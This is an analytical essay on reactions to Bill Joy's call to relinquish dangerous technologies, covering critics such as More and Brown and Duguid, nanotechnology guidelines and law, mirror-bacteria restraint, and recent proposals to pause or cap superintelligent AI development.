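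More objected on ethical grounds that Joy had treated the harm from relinquishment as small. Billions of people suffer from diseases that new technologies might cure, and More described ordinary aging and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity. To use invented figures, if giving up a technology delayed cures by ten years and caused 30 million deaths a year, 300 million people would die, or 5 percent of those alive in 2000. Someone who counted only people alive then would find relinquishment worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who also counted future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. More, however, expected partial relinquishment to increase the danger, in which case the deaths would bring no benefit.

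Giving up a dangerous technology disarms people only if they need that technology to defend themselves against it. The United States stopped making biological weapons but kept working on vaccines, which protect against an epidemic much better than biological weapons would. More's argument is stronger for AI, because defenders might need very capable AI to find and fix the weaknesses that an attacker's AI could exploit.

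More was also too quick to dismiss partial restraint. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first nuclear test, and each additional one would have increased the risk. But partial restraint helps less against something that can copy itself, because a single release could be enough to cause the harm.

### Whether society would apply the brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected mainly to Joy's forecast. In April 2000, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid 2000), they accused him of "tunnel vision". They argued that he saw technology rushing toward society but overlooked the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that could slow or redirect it.

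They gave the example of nuclear power. Enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but accidents, protests, regulations and treaties prevented this. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) added that experts in 1974 were still predicting 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was about 100. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up where it shouldn't have.

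Brown and Duguid argued that self-replication is never fully independent, because every replicator needs suitable surroundings. The first artificial replicators would be too fragile to survive outside carefully controlled conditions, so people could limit them through those conditions. They thought Joy relied too heavily on individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work. They wanted new institutions, like the many that Americans founded in the early 1900s in response to industrialization and crowded cities.

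They also warned against exaggerating threats. Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outgrow food production had helped justify Britain's harsh Poor Laws, and fear of new technology could similarly become an excuse to restrict civil liberties. They still thought Joy was right to raise the alarm, since a warning can lead people to prevent the harm.

Their examples are good evidence that society can slow a technology, but weaker evidence that it will do so in time. Opposition to nuclear power grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the world could recover from both. Public resistance is also usually limited to places where people dislike the product. Despite the boycotts, the worldwide area planted with genetically modified crops more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2019.

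Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or learning ability of a five-year-old. Although robots still lack a child's dexterity, language models now far surpass a young child's command of language. Brown and Duguid underestimated this technology about as badly as the enthusiasts of the 1950s overestimated nuclear power.

### How readers and other experts reacted

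Wired printed about ten pages of responses from 85 readers in its July 2000 issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to a mailing list whose members had already attacked the essay, expresses disappointment that most of the letters were favorable. Nearly all at least praised Joy for starting a public discussion, and many shared his fears. Others disagreed with him about the future, including George Dyson, who expected machines to incorporate people instead of replacing them. The magazine chose which letters to print, so they are only a rough guide to what readers thought.

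Robotics experts were less worried. Brown and Duguid cite a conference at MIT in 2000 where specialists collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans as zero on a scale from zero to five. Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, predicted that none of the forecasts by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* quotes his reason, that society would be unwilling to invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities. Investors have since spent far more than that on AI, though much less on robots.

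### Rules for replicators and the nanotechnology act

Joy's clearest effect on policy was a small one, on the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines for nanotechnology. The institute had begun writing them at a workshop in February 1999, more than a year before his essay appeared. In May 2000 it invited him to discuss a draft, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which could cover ordinary accidents but not the loss of the biosphere. *Foresight Guidelines* records that the next version took account of the discussion. It suggests cheaper insurance for companies that follow the rules, which would give them a financial reason to be careful.

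Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version that June. Its main rules for replicators were:

- They must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- They should depend on something nature does not supply, such as an artificial fuel, or on broadcast instructions.
- They should copy their instructions without errors, and developers should discourage them from evolving.
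- They should leave records that allow people to trace them.

These rules are a detailed version of Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. The rule about errors would also prevent the evolution that Moravec's argument requires.

The guidelines were voluntary and did not endorse a treaty. They argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. This assumes that so few people could succeed by themselves. But the institute expected full nanotechnology to take decades even with open research, so a small secret group might need far longer.

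In 2003, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed safety standards. The study was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption and defensive technologies. The act also required the government's research program to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing AI that exceeds human capacity.

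The publicity Joy attracted may have helped to put these subjects before Congress, but the list is closer to the Foresight guidelines than to his essay. The act as a whole did the opposite of what he wanted, authorizing about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years and requiring the program to speed up the technology's commercial use.

Congress also asked whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful products. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) answered that this already worked for materials and simple devices. In complicated products, a serious error becomes more likely as the number of parts grows, and simple self-assembly cannot correct its errors. If one atom in a million went to the wrong place, a nanobot with 70 million atoms would contain about 70 mistakes. More elaborate systems might correct them, but the council concluded that nobody could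 yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would become. That finding weakened the case for urgent restrictions on nanobots, though it did not rule out nanobots themselves.

### The call not to create mirror bacteria

The closest thing to Joy's proposal in recent science concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains only right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that infect bacteria probably couldn't attack it.

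In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems. They argued that nobody should create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to support attempts. They estimated the technology was at least a decade away. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked toward a mirror cell and stopped. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

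This is relinquishment much as Joy imagined it. Scientists identified a self-replicating danger, acted years before anyone could build it, and gave up some of their own research. They were far more specific than Joy, however, and would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The case of mirror bacteria also avoids some of the strongest objections to Joy's plan. Few laboratories have the skills to make a complete mirror bacterium, and companies have little to gain from one, so there is little competitive pressure to make it. Researchers working on defenses could also study possible treatments without building one. But neither the scientists' appeal nor UNESCO's recommendation is legally binding, and there is no inspection system like the one Joy proposed. The appeal may work while creating a mirror cell is difficult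 and expensive, but it would offer much less protection if a small laboratory could do it cheaply.

### Proposals to slow or ban superintelligent AI

AI is a harder test of Joy's proposal, because companies and governments badly want it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

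The bill resembles the broad relinquishment that Kurzweil and More criticized, and it would have legal force, which Joy's code of conduct lacked. An American law could not stop developers in other countries, so it would need something like the international agreements Joy had in mind. The bill would also have to separate useful work from dangerous work, which Joy admitted is hard. According to the Reason article's headline, the bill would criminalize today's AI.

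Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would block the design part of Moravec's second step, in which machines create their own successors. But AI companies already use their models in research, so regulators would have to decide how much help from a model to allow.

Some developers have proposed milder limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, as the United States did when it permanently gave up biological weapons in 1969. But Anthropic's delay was temporary. It planned to start training in January and continued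 smaller-scale research in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Like Joy, Altman and Brockman were willing to give up a technology altogether, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But the limits would change over time, and the agreement would not bind a company that refused to join.

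OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to tell when a model had reached a limit. Joy never suggested a comparable measure for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. If he is right, a company could make a model considerably more dangerous without appearing to exceed the limit.
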